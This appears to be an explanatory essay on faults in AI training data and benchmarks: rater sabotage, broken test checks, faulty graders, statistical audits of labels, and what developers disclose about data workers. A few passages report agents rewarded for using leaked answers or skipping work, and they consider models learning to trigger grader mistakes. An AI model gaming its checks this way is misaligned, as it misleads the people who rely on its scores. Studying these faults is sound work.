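Some bad work is deliberate. Another contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either choose answers at random or pick the worst one to sabotage the training, but doubted that this made much difference with hundreds of others rating. The contractor is roughly right when many people rate each answer. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer and a tenth of the raters choose against their own preference, the measured share drops only to 66 per cent. When just one person rates each item, there are no other ratings to offset a saboteur's.

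### Tests that reject right answers

Faults are easier to measure in a test than in preference data, because experts can correct the test and score the models again. In SWE-Bench Pro, a test built by Scale AI, models change real software and hidden checks test the result. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

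OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken. Many of the hidden checks required details that were not in the instructions, so working programs failed. Others tested so little that an unfinished program could pass.

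OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken but gives no corrected scores. Its figures still make the top score suspect. The best models went from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months. By the lower count, 72.6 per cent of the tasks are sound and another 4.1 per cent have checks that are too lax, so a model that passed all of these would score about 77 per cent. The best model must therefore have passed some of the other broken tasks, perhaps by guessing the missing details or because it had seen the original code in training.

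OpenAI is not a neutral judge of this test because it sells models that are scored on it. On the other hand, its engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter selected, so they may have missed faults in the other 445.

More review would not necessarily have prevented this. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier test, SWE-bench Verified, for which three engineers independently examined each of 1,699 problems, and only 500 were kept. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of the 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models could not solve reliably, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Those 82 problems made up 16 per cent of the test, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, and developers could easily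 have mistaken the lack of further progress for a limit of their models.

Physics tests have similar faults. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six physics tests, including three made up of original questions by experts in the field. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key wrote the same value as √6P/18. In other cases the key was wrong or the question lacked a necessary assumption.

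| Test | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |

The CMT-Benchmark result is the more convincing of the two large gains on expert-written questions. The physicists repaired 29 of its questions and dropped only one, so the model must have given many right answers that the original test had marked wrong. They dropped 86 questions from HLE-Physics, which by itself would have raised the model's score to about 82 per cent if it had failed all of them.

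For that test, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. If the model had given the same wrong answer as the key, the question stayed in and the model kept the credit. The corrected score may therefore be somewhat too high, though the original was clearly too low. Anyone who received only the 116 remaining questions would not know that the original score was too low or that the corrected one may be too high.

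### Training on faulty graders

In a training environment, a faulty grader affects the model itself as well as its score. The model tries a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever the grader rewarded.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes faulty graders in TMax, a large collection of environments in which an AI agent works through typed computer commands. Some graders rewarded agents that had found a leaked answer or skipped part of the task. Others gave no credit for a correct solution because the reference answer was wrong. A model trained on 3,500 randomly chosen TMax environments averaged 17.7 across four tests, clearly below the researchers' own model. On one test, it scored 20.3 against 23.0. The researchers attribute the gap in part to poor graders, but the two models' training tasks may have differed in other ways.

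Faulty checks do not always cause much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models to program using checks known to let some wrong programs through. The average effect on new problems was limited, and the models did not earn more undeserved rewards as training went on. But two of the models had only about a billion parameters, and a more capable model may be better at finding gaps in the checks.

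*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews such studies and concludes that the kind of error matters more than the number, which would make these results easier to reconcile. Random mistakes mostly slow training down. If a model can learn to trigger a mistake, its progress may stall or collapse. Mistakes that the model can't trigger, but that occur on particular kinds of task, may gradually reduce its accuracy.

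A vendor's statement that its grader is 95 per cent accurate is consistent with all three possibilities. It can also obscure where the mistakes are concentrated. One grader in the review rejected 0.6 per cent of the correct answers to the easiest problems and 49 per cent of those to the hardest. The same grader caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 per cent of those from stronger ones, so an accuracy figure that was right on delivery may be badly out of date by the end of training.

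## Can a buyer find the faults by testing the delivered data?

A buyer would have little need for a process record if it could find every fault by testing the data. Buyers of other goods often rely on testing. The American military, for example, judged deliveries of equipment by inspecting a sample. Testing also has an advantage over paperwork, because it may catch bad answers from someone using a rented account, even though the file for that account describes a different person.

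How well this works depends on whether the buyer can recognise a bad label, and on whether workers make their mistakes separately or together.

### Relabelling a random sample

The simplest test is to draw items at random from the delivered file, have a trusted expert label them without seeing the original labels, and count the differences.

Suppose workers fabricated 5 per cent of the items and the expert always recognises a fabrication. Each item in the sample has a 95 per cent chance of being genuine, so the chance that n items include no fabrication is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 items this is just under 5 per cent, so the buyer has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fabrication. If workers fabricated only 1 per cent, the buyer needs 299 items for the same chance. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

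An expert who recognises only half the fabrications must check 119 items instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding one. If a fabrication looks exactly like honest work, as a chatbot's choice between two answers does, the expert cannot detect it in a sample of any size.

Measuring an error rate takes far more items than finding one error. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculate that if 5 per cent of a batch of 1,000 items is wrong, a sample of 100 gives an estimate with a margin of plus or minus 4 points. Doubling the sample narrows the margin to only 2.75 points. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), only 18 per cent of publications about human-annotated datasets reported an error rate, and the median sample was 200 items.

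A buyer that only has to accept or reject a batch can often inspect fewer items. It decides beforehand which error rate is good enough and which is too high, then checks items one at a time until the evidence is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a dataset for recognising names in text, in which 6.4 per cent of sentences contain an error. With limits of 1 and 3 per cent, checking one at a time took 92 sentences on average, while a fixed-size sample took 585. The method saved much less on a set of film reviews with 2 per cent errors, because that rate lies between the two limits.

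Preference data are harder to check, because an expert who disagrees with a worker may simply have different taste. If 70 per cent of careful people prefer one answer in each pair and 30 per cent prefer the other, a careful worker and a careful expert will agree on 58 per cent of pairs. A worker who guesses will agree with the expert on 50 per cent. The expert would have to relabel about 420 pairs for each worker to tell a careful worker from a guesser with a 5 per cent risk of error either way.

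*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, in three well-known preference datasets, experts would have to check 100 to 500 items to judge one worker reliably, even under optimistic assumptions. The paper points out that a company able to pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

### Gold questions and bonuses

A buyer can also hide its own gold questions in an order before sending it to the vendor. The buyer then needs an expert only once for each question, however many workers answer it, at least until workers learn to recognize the gold questions.

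Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question must have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work. To find such questions, they used a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and picked the pairs for which its predictions were most confident. In most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90 per cent of the most confident tenth of pairs.

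They then tested these questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. People who got all of them right were clearly more accurate on the other items than people who missed at least one. The difference was smaller when the check was a planted instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common alternative that is easier to spot.

Gold questions of this kind cover only clear-cut cases, so a worker can pass them and still judge close cases badly. If the reward model scores long answers higher, a worker who also prefers them may pass too.

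The same researchers analyse a contract that pays every worker a base wage and adds a bonus if her answers to n gold questions pass a threshold. The chance of misjudging a worker whose effort never changes falls exponentially as n grows. But workers can adjust their effort, so a longer test does not solve the problem quickly. As the test becomes more precise, a worker can ease off until she is only just likely to pass.

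If pay jumps at a quality threshold, the company's loss, compared with an ideal in which it could observe effort directly, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would still leave about 42 per cent of the original loss. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, if pay rises steadily with measured quality. The same increase in questions would then leave 25 per cent of the loss.

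These results assume that workers dislike risk, that each extra bit of effort is more of a burden to them than the last, and that pay stays within fixed limits. The company must also know enough about that burden to set the bonus correctly. The Prolific experiment compared types of gold question and did not test the predicted rate.

Both models also have the company pay the worker directly, whereas a vendor in between might keep the bonus. The developer can still tie the vendor's fee to the gold questions without knowing who answered them. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide based on a workshop with Bloomberg's project managers, similarly suggests that a flat rate with quality targets may produce better work than payment per item.

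### Asking the same person twice

If a worker labels some pairs twice, her first answers can also stand in for an expert's. A careful worker will usually make the same choice again, whatever her taste, while one who guesses will do so only half the time and has a 1 in 32 chance of being consistent on all five of five repeated pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend this method for preference data because it is much cheaper than having an expert relabel 420 pairs. However, a worker who always picks the longer answer will pass, and so will one who asks a chatbot that gives the same reply both times.

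Ghafouri and colleagues use consistency to ask whether ratings reflect any real preference. Their paper, subtitled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, proposes four checks:

- whether a person rates the same item similarly at different times
- whether small changes in wording alter the rating
- whether the order of the answers matters
- whether the person takes consistent positions on related items

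They applied the first two to existing data. In PRISM, people had scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people had rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each person's ratings of similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20 per cent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. One person had given the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another had rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

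The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of error. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, and the requests in four of those pairs differed in meaning, so people had reason to rate them differently. On the other three pairs, where the requests were equivalent, 29 per cent of the ratings still differed by more than 15 points.

Inconsistent raters also gave different verdicts from consistent ones. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters from this dataset reversed 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts on harm, but removing any group of raters would flip some close majorities. The 13-point gap is therefore better evidence that the two groups differed. Part of that gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be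 inconsistent.

The filtered verdicts are not necessarily better, since a rater can be consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a model. They found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a vendor could not easily screen out inconsistent raters when recruiting. A buyer can't check most widely used preference datasets this way, because the same person rarely rates the same item twice.

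### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If several workers label each item, a buyer can estimate their accuracy from the labels alone. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, works in a loop:

1. Take the majority's label as a first guess at the right answer to each item.
2. Compare each worker's labels with these guesses to estimate how often the worker makes each kind of mistake.
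3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to workers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method can correct a majority. Suppose one chemist, who is right 90 per cent of the time, chooses one of two answers, and two others, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, choose the other. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, her choice alone would make the odds 9 to 1 in favour of her answer, and theirs alone would make them 2.25 to 1 against it (1.5 × 1.5). Taken together, the three choices make the odds 4 to 1 that she is right.

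Multiplying probabilities like this is valid only if the workers make their mistakes independently. If three independent workers are each 80 per cent accurate, all three are right on 51.2 per cent of items and exactly two on another 38.4 per cent, so the majority is right on 89.6 per cent. If all three paste the same answer from a chatbot that is also 80 per cent accurate, the majority is right on only 80 per cent. Yet the workers agree perfectly, so the method would estimate that each is 100 per cent accurate.

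The result is even worse if only two of the three workers copy the chatbot. They always outvote the honest worker, so the method treats the chatbot's answers as correct and the two copiers as perfect. The honest worker is as accurate as the chatbot but agrees with it on 68 per cent of items, so she appears to be the worst of the three. A vendor that dismissed the lowest scorer would lose the only worker who did not copy.

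Tests on chatbots confirm that the method can fail when labellers share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which combined the labels of several chatbots, the method did worse than a simple majority vote on one of four datasets. Knowing each labeller's true accuracy does not solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three labellers in which a calculation that assumes they err independently chooses the wrong label, even though it uses their true accuracies.

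### Why the labels cannot reveal a shared bias

Suppose that in each of two orders, 80 per cent of chemists prefer the first answer to a question. That answer is correct in one order, but in the other it is wrong and most chemists choose it because it is longer. The labels are identical, so any calculation that uses only them must give the same result for both orders.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, calculate what repeated checking can achieve. In one case, a wrong label that fits the checkers' shared bias passes inspection as often as a correct label that gets no help from the bias. Suppose a buyer starts out 70 per cent confident that a label is correct and sees a 20 per cent chance that the checkers share such a bias. If the label is wrong and the checkers do share the bias, the buyer's confidence in the label will settle at about 90 per cent, however many inspections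 follow. A buyer that treated every inspection as independent evidence would become almost certain that the wrong label was correct.

The buyer needs evidence that isn't biased in the same way. The buyer could look up the correct answer, or shorten the long answer without changing its content and see whether chemists still prefer it.

Different chatbots do not make mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. The models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Statistically, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Labels from three workers who each consult a different chatbot may therefore provide little more evidence than a label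 from one. A buyer that uses a chatbot to check those labels may also miss the mistakes that the workers' chatbots made.

Hossain and colleagues could measure this only because they had trusted answers to compare against. They recommend that anyone who combines chatbots' judgements first collect a small set of trusted answers.

### Paying workers to agree

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes for work without an answer key. A simple version pays two workers whenever they give the same answer, but they can earn the full amount if both always choose the first option. A better version bases pay on how often workers' answers to the same question match, minus how often their answers to different questions match. If everyone always chooses the first option, both rates are 100 per cent and nobody earns anything.

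Two honest chemists who are each 80 per cent accurate agree on 68 per cent of questions with two possible answers. If each option is correct half the time, their answers to different questions match 50 per cent of the time. Each chemist earns the difference, 0.18 points per question. Two workers who copy the same chatbot agree on every question, so each earns 0.50, almost three times as much.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no general scheme based only on workers' reports can guarantee that honest work pays best, because workers can always coordinate on something easy to observe, such as the length of an answer. A simpler scheme compares a random share of the work with a trusted person's answers and pays a flat rate for the rest. They found that it required fewer trusted answers than any scheme they examined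 that combined spot checks with peer prediction.

A buyer that suspects workers of copying a chatbot can do better by asking the chatbot the same questions. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares workers only within sets of questions that the buyer's chatbot answered the same way. If that chatbot always gives the same answers as the copiers, they earn nothing for agreeing with each other. In the example above, honest chemists would still earn about 0.12 points per question if the chatbot is also 80 per cent accurate and makes different mistakes from theirs.

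The researchers tested the idea on real preference data after replacing some workers with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. Given a randomly chosen original worker and a cheat, their method scored the original worker higher 85 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Dawid and Skene's method. The researchers' method works best if the buyer guesses which chatbot the workers use. It may miss workers who mix the chatbot's answers with their own judgement in a more calculated way than simply copying some of them.

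### Training a model on the data

Developers can also test data by training one copy of a model with the new data and another without, then comparing the two. This is the most direct test of whether the data were worth buying, and it can reveal useless data even when nobody can say what is wrong with them.

Small differences are hard to measure, however. If a model answers about 60 per cent of 500 test questions correctly, its score has a standard error of roughly 2.2 percentage points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance. A few hundred fabricated items in a large dataset may have no measurable effect on the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues add that developers usually mix many workers' labels with data from other sources, which makes it nearly impossible to attribute a result to one worker.

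The comparison also depends on who judges the new model. If the judges share the original workers' preference for long answers, the model will appear to improve as its answers get longer. A developer could avoid this by using judges from elsewhere, but it would need to know where the original workers came from.

### Which tests depend on worker codes

Several of these tests require the buyer to know which labels came from the same person. An anonymous code for each worker is enough, but vendors may withhold even that.

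| Test | What it can find | What it misses | Worker codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a sample | Errors that an expert recognises | Fabrications that look genuine | Needed only to trace errors |
| Gold questions | Carelessness or ignorance on clear-cut items | Poor judgement on close cases | Needed to score individuals |
| Repeated questions | Guessing and unstable opinions | Consistent habits and copied answers | Needed |
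| Dawid and Skene's method | Workers who make their own mistakes | Mistakes that most workers share | Needed |
| Peer prediction | Guessing, and copying from a known chatbot | Other shared shortcuts | Needed |
| Training a model | Data with a clear effect on the model | Small faults, and biases that the test shares | Not needed |

Only two tests work on any delivered file: relabelling items and training a model on the data. For the other tests, the buyer must plan ahead by planting gold questions, repeating items or ordering several labels per item. If the vendor delivers only one final label per item, the buyer can no longer compare the workers.

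Codes also help a buyer deal with a fault once it is found. Suppose one of twenty workers fabricated all her items, which make up 5 per cent of the dataset. A random sample of 59 items will typically contain about three of them. With codes, the buyer can see that all three came from the same person and discard the rest of her work. Without codes, it knows only that the fabricated share of the dataset is probably between 1 and 14 per cent, and it would have to recheck every item to remove the fabrications. Codes are less useful if several people share an account, because one code then covers all of them.

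Even with codes, these tests cover only the labels the vendor delivered. They can't show what the vendor discarded, who never saw the advertisement, or whether the people in a recording understood what they had agreed to.

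## How much is disclosed voluntarily, and do documentation standards help?

The buyer has to learn from the vendor whatever tests on the data cannot show, and everyone else has to learn it from the buyer or the vendor. Three recent studies measured how much AI developers and researchers publish about the people behind their data.

### What developers disclosed about their data workers

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have rated large AI developers on how much they make public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, with one point for each sufficient answer. Seven companies answered the questions themselves. The team searched public documents for the other six, which included Anthropic and xAI. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The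 companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures are hard to compare. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made some of the old ones stricter. Four of the companies were new and averaged 21.5, while the nine rated in both years averaged about 49 in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but it did not do so in 2025.

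Twelve of the questions were about how the companies acquired their data.

| Points out of 12 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 12 | IBM |
| 11 | AI21 Labs |
| 7 | Writer |
| 4 | Google, Meta |
| 3 | Anthropic |
| 2 | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek |
| 1 | OpenAI |
| 0 | Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |

Three of the twelve concerned data that people had made for the model:

- the five largest sources of such data, such as a named vendor
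- the instructions the developer gave to each source
- the workers' pay, location and protections

OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none of these three points. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists all three as "Not disclosed". Anthropic disclosed slightly more. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company gets human-made data from its own teams and from "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and considers further details proprietary. It also described standards for the workers' wellbeing, but not their pay.

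A developer could have earned the point on pay and protections by admitting that it did not know how the workers were treated. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did, so their zeros could mean either that they lack this information or that they are withholding it.

IBM earned all three points for a different reason, having acquired no new human-made data to describe. But Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists Scale, presumably Scale AI, among the companies from which IBM licensed existing data, and the three questions do not cover the people who made that data. IBM also generated training data with other companies' models, including Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) points out that Mistral disclosed nothing about the feedback behind this model except that it used "a paired feedback dataset". If people supplied that feedback, their preferences may have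 influenced IBM's model even though IBM never hired them.

A developer could answer all three questions in full without explaining how the workers were screened or how their work was checked. A reader could therefore learn little from a high score about whether the data are valid.

### From forty contractors to one sentence

OpenAI used to publish much more. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, reports that the company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site. Candidates had to pass a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers about which answers were better. The paper includes the results of a small survey of the workers' backgrounds and excerpts from their instructions. The workers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and most comparisons were labelled by only one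 person each because using more would have cost too much.

Readers can learn from these details that OpenAI preferred workers who shared its researchers' judgement, and that it got no second opinion on most of its labels.

AI developers now usually describe a new model in a system card, a document about its training, safety tests and risks. The 2025 system card for OpenAI's o3 describes where the data came from in one sentence, which includes material that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Another sentence refers to "rigorous filtering". European law requires OpenAI to summarize the training data for GPT-5.2, a later model, and that summary similarly lists "human-generated text" as one component.

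A short passage in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, also from 2025, describes how crowd workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. Anthropic promises to work only with platforms that believe in fair pay and safe workplaces, and refers to standards in its Inbound Services Agreement, a contract it publishes online. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, contains almost the same promise, according to an excerpt on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. But it refers to "procurement contracts" instead of the published agreement, which makes the standards harder for an outsider to find.

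These passages concern how platforms treat workers. They do not give the number of workers, any entry test or the rate of agreement, so a reader cannot use them to judge the preference data.

The comparison is a little unfair to today's developers. The InstructGPT paper introduced a training method, and readers could not have assessed it without knowing about the data. A system card mainly describes what a finished model can do and how dangerous it is. A developer with many vendors would also need far more than a paragraph to describe them, but it could publish a table with one row per vendor or put the information in a separate document.

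Other voluntary reports do not necessarily fill the gap. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is a questionnaire for AI developers. One question is how they promote data quality and reduce harmful bias, including during data collection. Anthropic answered by referring readers to its model report.

Chalkidis examined three years of documents on six families of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. He tried to answer ten questions about each family, such as who had decided what the model should value and how the developer had hired, selected and trained annotators. Developers mostly explained what kind of judgement they had collected, such as a choice between two answers, and how they had used it in training. They revealed little about how they had chosen and trained the annotators, how the annotators' backgrounds might have influenced the data, or how they had filtered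 the data.

He also found that recent documents disclose less about human feedback than older ones. One innocent explanation is that developers increasingly train models on other models' judgements, so there may be fewer people to describe. Chalkidis worries that developers still rely on these workers but don't disclose them. The trade described earlier suggests he is right, at least about expert data, since AI developers were paying Mercor hundreds of millions of dollars in the first half of 2026.

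His survey is one person's reading of long documents. No second reader checked it, and it does not count how many questions each company answered. But it probably does not exaggerate the secrecy, because he left out Mistral, whose documents contained almost nothing relevant, and he mentions that information about the other companies was sometimes in the appendices of 100-page reports.

### Why researchers report more about recruitment

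Academic papers look much better at first. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It searched the main conferences and one journal for papers from 2018 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts suggested human annotation, and found 1,603 usable papers with 2,667 annotation tasks. It counted tasks because a single paper may use students for one and crowdworkers for another.

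| What the paper reports | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the annotators were recruited | 90.4% |
| The annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| The number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| The annotation guidelines, released to readers | 34.1% |
| The annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| How the annotators were trained | 18.7% |

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted this information. To test it, the researchers annotated 41 papers themselves and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model's agreement with the settled answers, corrected for chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Two human readers working separately reached 0.59 with each other, so the model did about as well as a person. The model cost about €4 per candidate paper, while human annotation cost roughly €150 for each of the 41.

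An agreement of 0.6 is still modest. The human readers disagreed most where papers were vague, including on recruitment, expertise and guidelines, so the percentages for these items are less certain than they look. The true rates across the field are probably lower, because the search favoured papers that emphasise their annotation.

The 90.4 per cent figure can also mislead, because a paper counts as reporting its recruitment strategy if it mentions hiring crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, even if it leaves out the advertisement, the entry test and how many people failed. By that standard, Anthropic has also disclosed something by saying that it uses its own teams and outside vendors. Research papers are more open than system cards, but the gap is smaller than the figure suggests.

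Part of the remaining gap comes from who recruited the workers. Researchers who posted a task themselves know where they posted it, but a developer that ordered data from Mercor may not know which advertisement brought in which worker. Reviewers can also reject a research paper that does not explain its data, whereas a developer that published such an explanation would help its competitors.

Disclosure also depends on what the data is for. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that researchers report substantially more when they are creating a dataset than when people are only evaluating a model's output. In evaluation papers, researchers more often leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. A system card resembles an evaluation paper because its subject is the model. Since academics also leave out these details, the finding suggests that commercial secrecy is only one reason companies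 disclose so little about annotators.

### What documentation formats cover

Researchers have designed several forms to make this kind of reporting routine. The best known is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They compared it to the sheet that comes with an electronic component and lists its operating limits. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it should be used for.

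One datasheet question covers who collected the data and how much they were paid. Others cover how a sample was chosen, what errors the creators know about, and whether they kept the raw data after cleaning. That last question is useful to a buyer that wants to know what the vendor's reviewers changed. But datasheets are meant for all kinds of datasets, including weather records and scraped web pages, so they include little about recruiting and supervising annotators.

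*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Mark Díaz and colleagues, is a form specifically for annotated data. It includes questions about which perspectives the task needed, whether the researchers selected annotators by demographic characteristics, and what platform they used. The researchers must also explain how they defined and measured quality, whether they analysed patterns of disagreement, and how the individual answers relate to the final label. A vendor that had delivered only the items on which two chemists agreed would have to say so to answer the last question honestly.

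Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, has written guidelines for companies that commission data work. They recommend paying workers more than the local living wage, running a pilot, choosing workers who suit the task, testing the instructions and giving workers a way to communicate with the company. The organisation later added guidance on dealing with vendors and a template for companies to report publicly on their practices. Its main concern is how workers are treated.

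Questions about working conditions and questions about validity often appear side by side on such forms, but they serve different purposes.

| Format | Working conditions | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Pay, ethical review | Sampling, known errors, cleaning, whether the raw data survive |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Pay and how it was set | Perspectives, selection, quality measures, disagreement |
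| Partnership on AI's guidelines | Living wage, a channel for workers' concerns | Pilot, suitable workers, tested instructions |
| The 2025 transparency index | Pay, location, protections | Sources, instructions |

Favorable information about a vendor's working conditions doesn't show that its data are valid. A vendor may pay its chemists generously and still deliver poor data because they all prefer long answers, and an underpaid chemist may label every item correctly.

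Some facts bear on both labour conditions and data quality. Payment per item, for example, can reward skimming, so even a buyer with no interest in labour rights should ask how the vendor pays its workers. The answer would be more informative than a promise of fair pay.

A form also works only if the answers are specific. Suppose a vendor fills in a datasheet for the chemistry order and writes that qualified chemists labelled the data, that they earned more than the living wage, and that a second chemist reviewed every label. All this could be true of a careful batch or a careless one. It would help more to know that 200 people applied and 70 passed the test, that reviewers changed 9 per cent of labels, and that the vendor discarded 320 of 1,000 items because the chemists disagreed. None of the formats above requires figures this precise, but a conscientious vendor could include them.

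Gebru and Díaz and their respective colleagues intended their forms for dataset creators, but when a dataset is bought, the vendor or its subcontractors have done much of the creating. A buyer that completes a datasheet without their help may have to leave the most important answers blank.

### Did a checklist improve reporting?

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist that authors must fill in when they submit papers. They may answer "no" to a question and explain why. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used their data to see whether reporting improved.

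Each annotation task's score is the number of details the paper reports about it divided by the number that apply to it. Ten details apply to every task, including recruitment, training, pay and the number of annotators. Others count only where they make sense. For example, a task with a single annotator is not marked down for omitting inter-annotator agreement. If only the ten basic details apply and a paper reports four, the task scores 0.4.

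The researchers then fitted a trend to the yearly averages from 2018 to 2021, extended it forward, and compared it with later scores. Reporting had been improving steadily before the checklist. Scores rose modestly in 2022 and kept improving afterwards, but more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement.

The slowdown may be partly due to more papers using people to evaluate models, since such papers report less. This doesn't fully explain it, because reporting also levelled off among papers that created datasets. The researchers suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. The ACL based its checklist on a similar one that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced in 2021.

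This is weak evidence that checklists fail. It rests on only eight yearly averages, four on each side of the change, and lacks a comparable group of papers without a checklist. The earlier trend may also be a poor guide to what would have happened without the checklist, because a score that cannot exceed 1 has to level off eventually and authors probably add the easiest details first.

The checklist also covers only part of what the score measures. Its questions on human annotators cover the text of the instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethical approval, and demographics, but not how annotators were trained or how their disagreements were resolved. Even if the checklist had raised the reporting of guidelines and pay by 20 percentage points each, the average score on tasks where only the ten basic details apply would have risen by just 4 points (2 × 20 / 10), which would be easy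 to miss.

The low figures in the table above are more worrying for anyone relying on voluntary standards. Across the whole period, researchers released their guidelines for only about a third of tasks, even though they wrote many of those guidelines themselves and had no vendor to consult.

### What vendors wrote on 39 FactSheets

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, provides a better test of what companies disclose to buyers than research papers do, since papers have no customers. It created the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for companies that want to sell AI systems to public bodies. More than 600 public-sector organisations now belong to the coalition, and a company must normally complete a FactSheet before it can join.

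These companies sell finished systems, such as chatbots for residents or tools that review building permits, not datasets. But a city that buys a chatbot is in much the same position as a developer that buys chemistry ratings, because neither saw how the product was made.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed all 39 completed FactSheets submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. The team also interviewed nine people from companies that sell AI systems and ten public officials.

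The vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. They disclosed much less about training data, where 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle one, and only 7 the highest. One vendor wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Even vendors with the middle score rarely specified where their data came from. The maker of a permit-review tool, for instance, had trained it on project files from municipalities but did not name the municipalities.

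Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned some measure such as accuracy. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not compare two products. Some reported how much time customers would save, which is useful but does not show whether the system makes mistakes.

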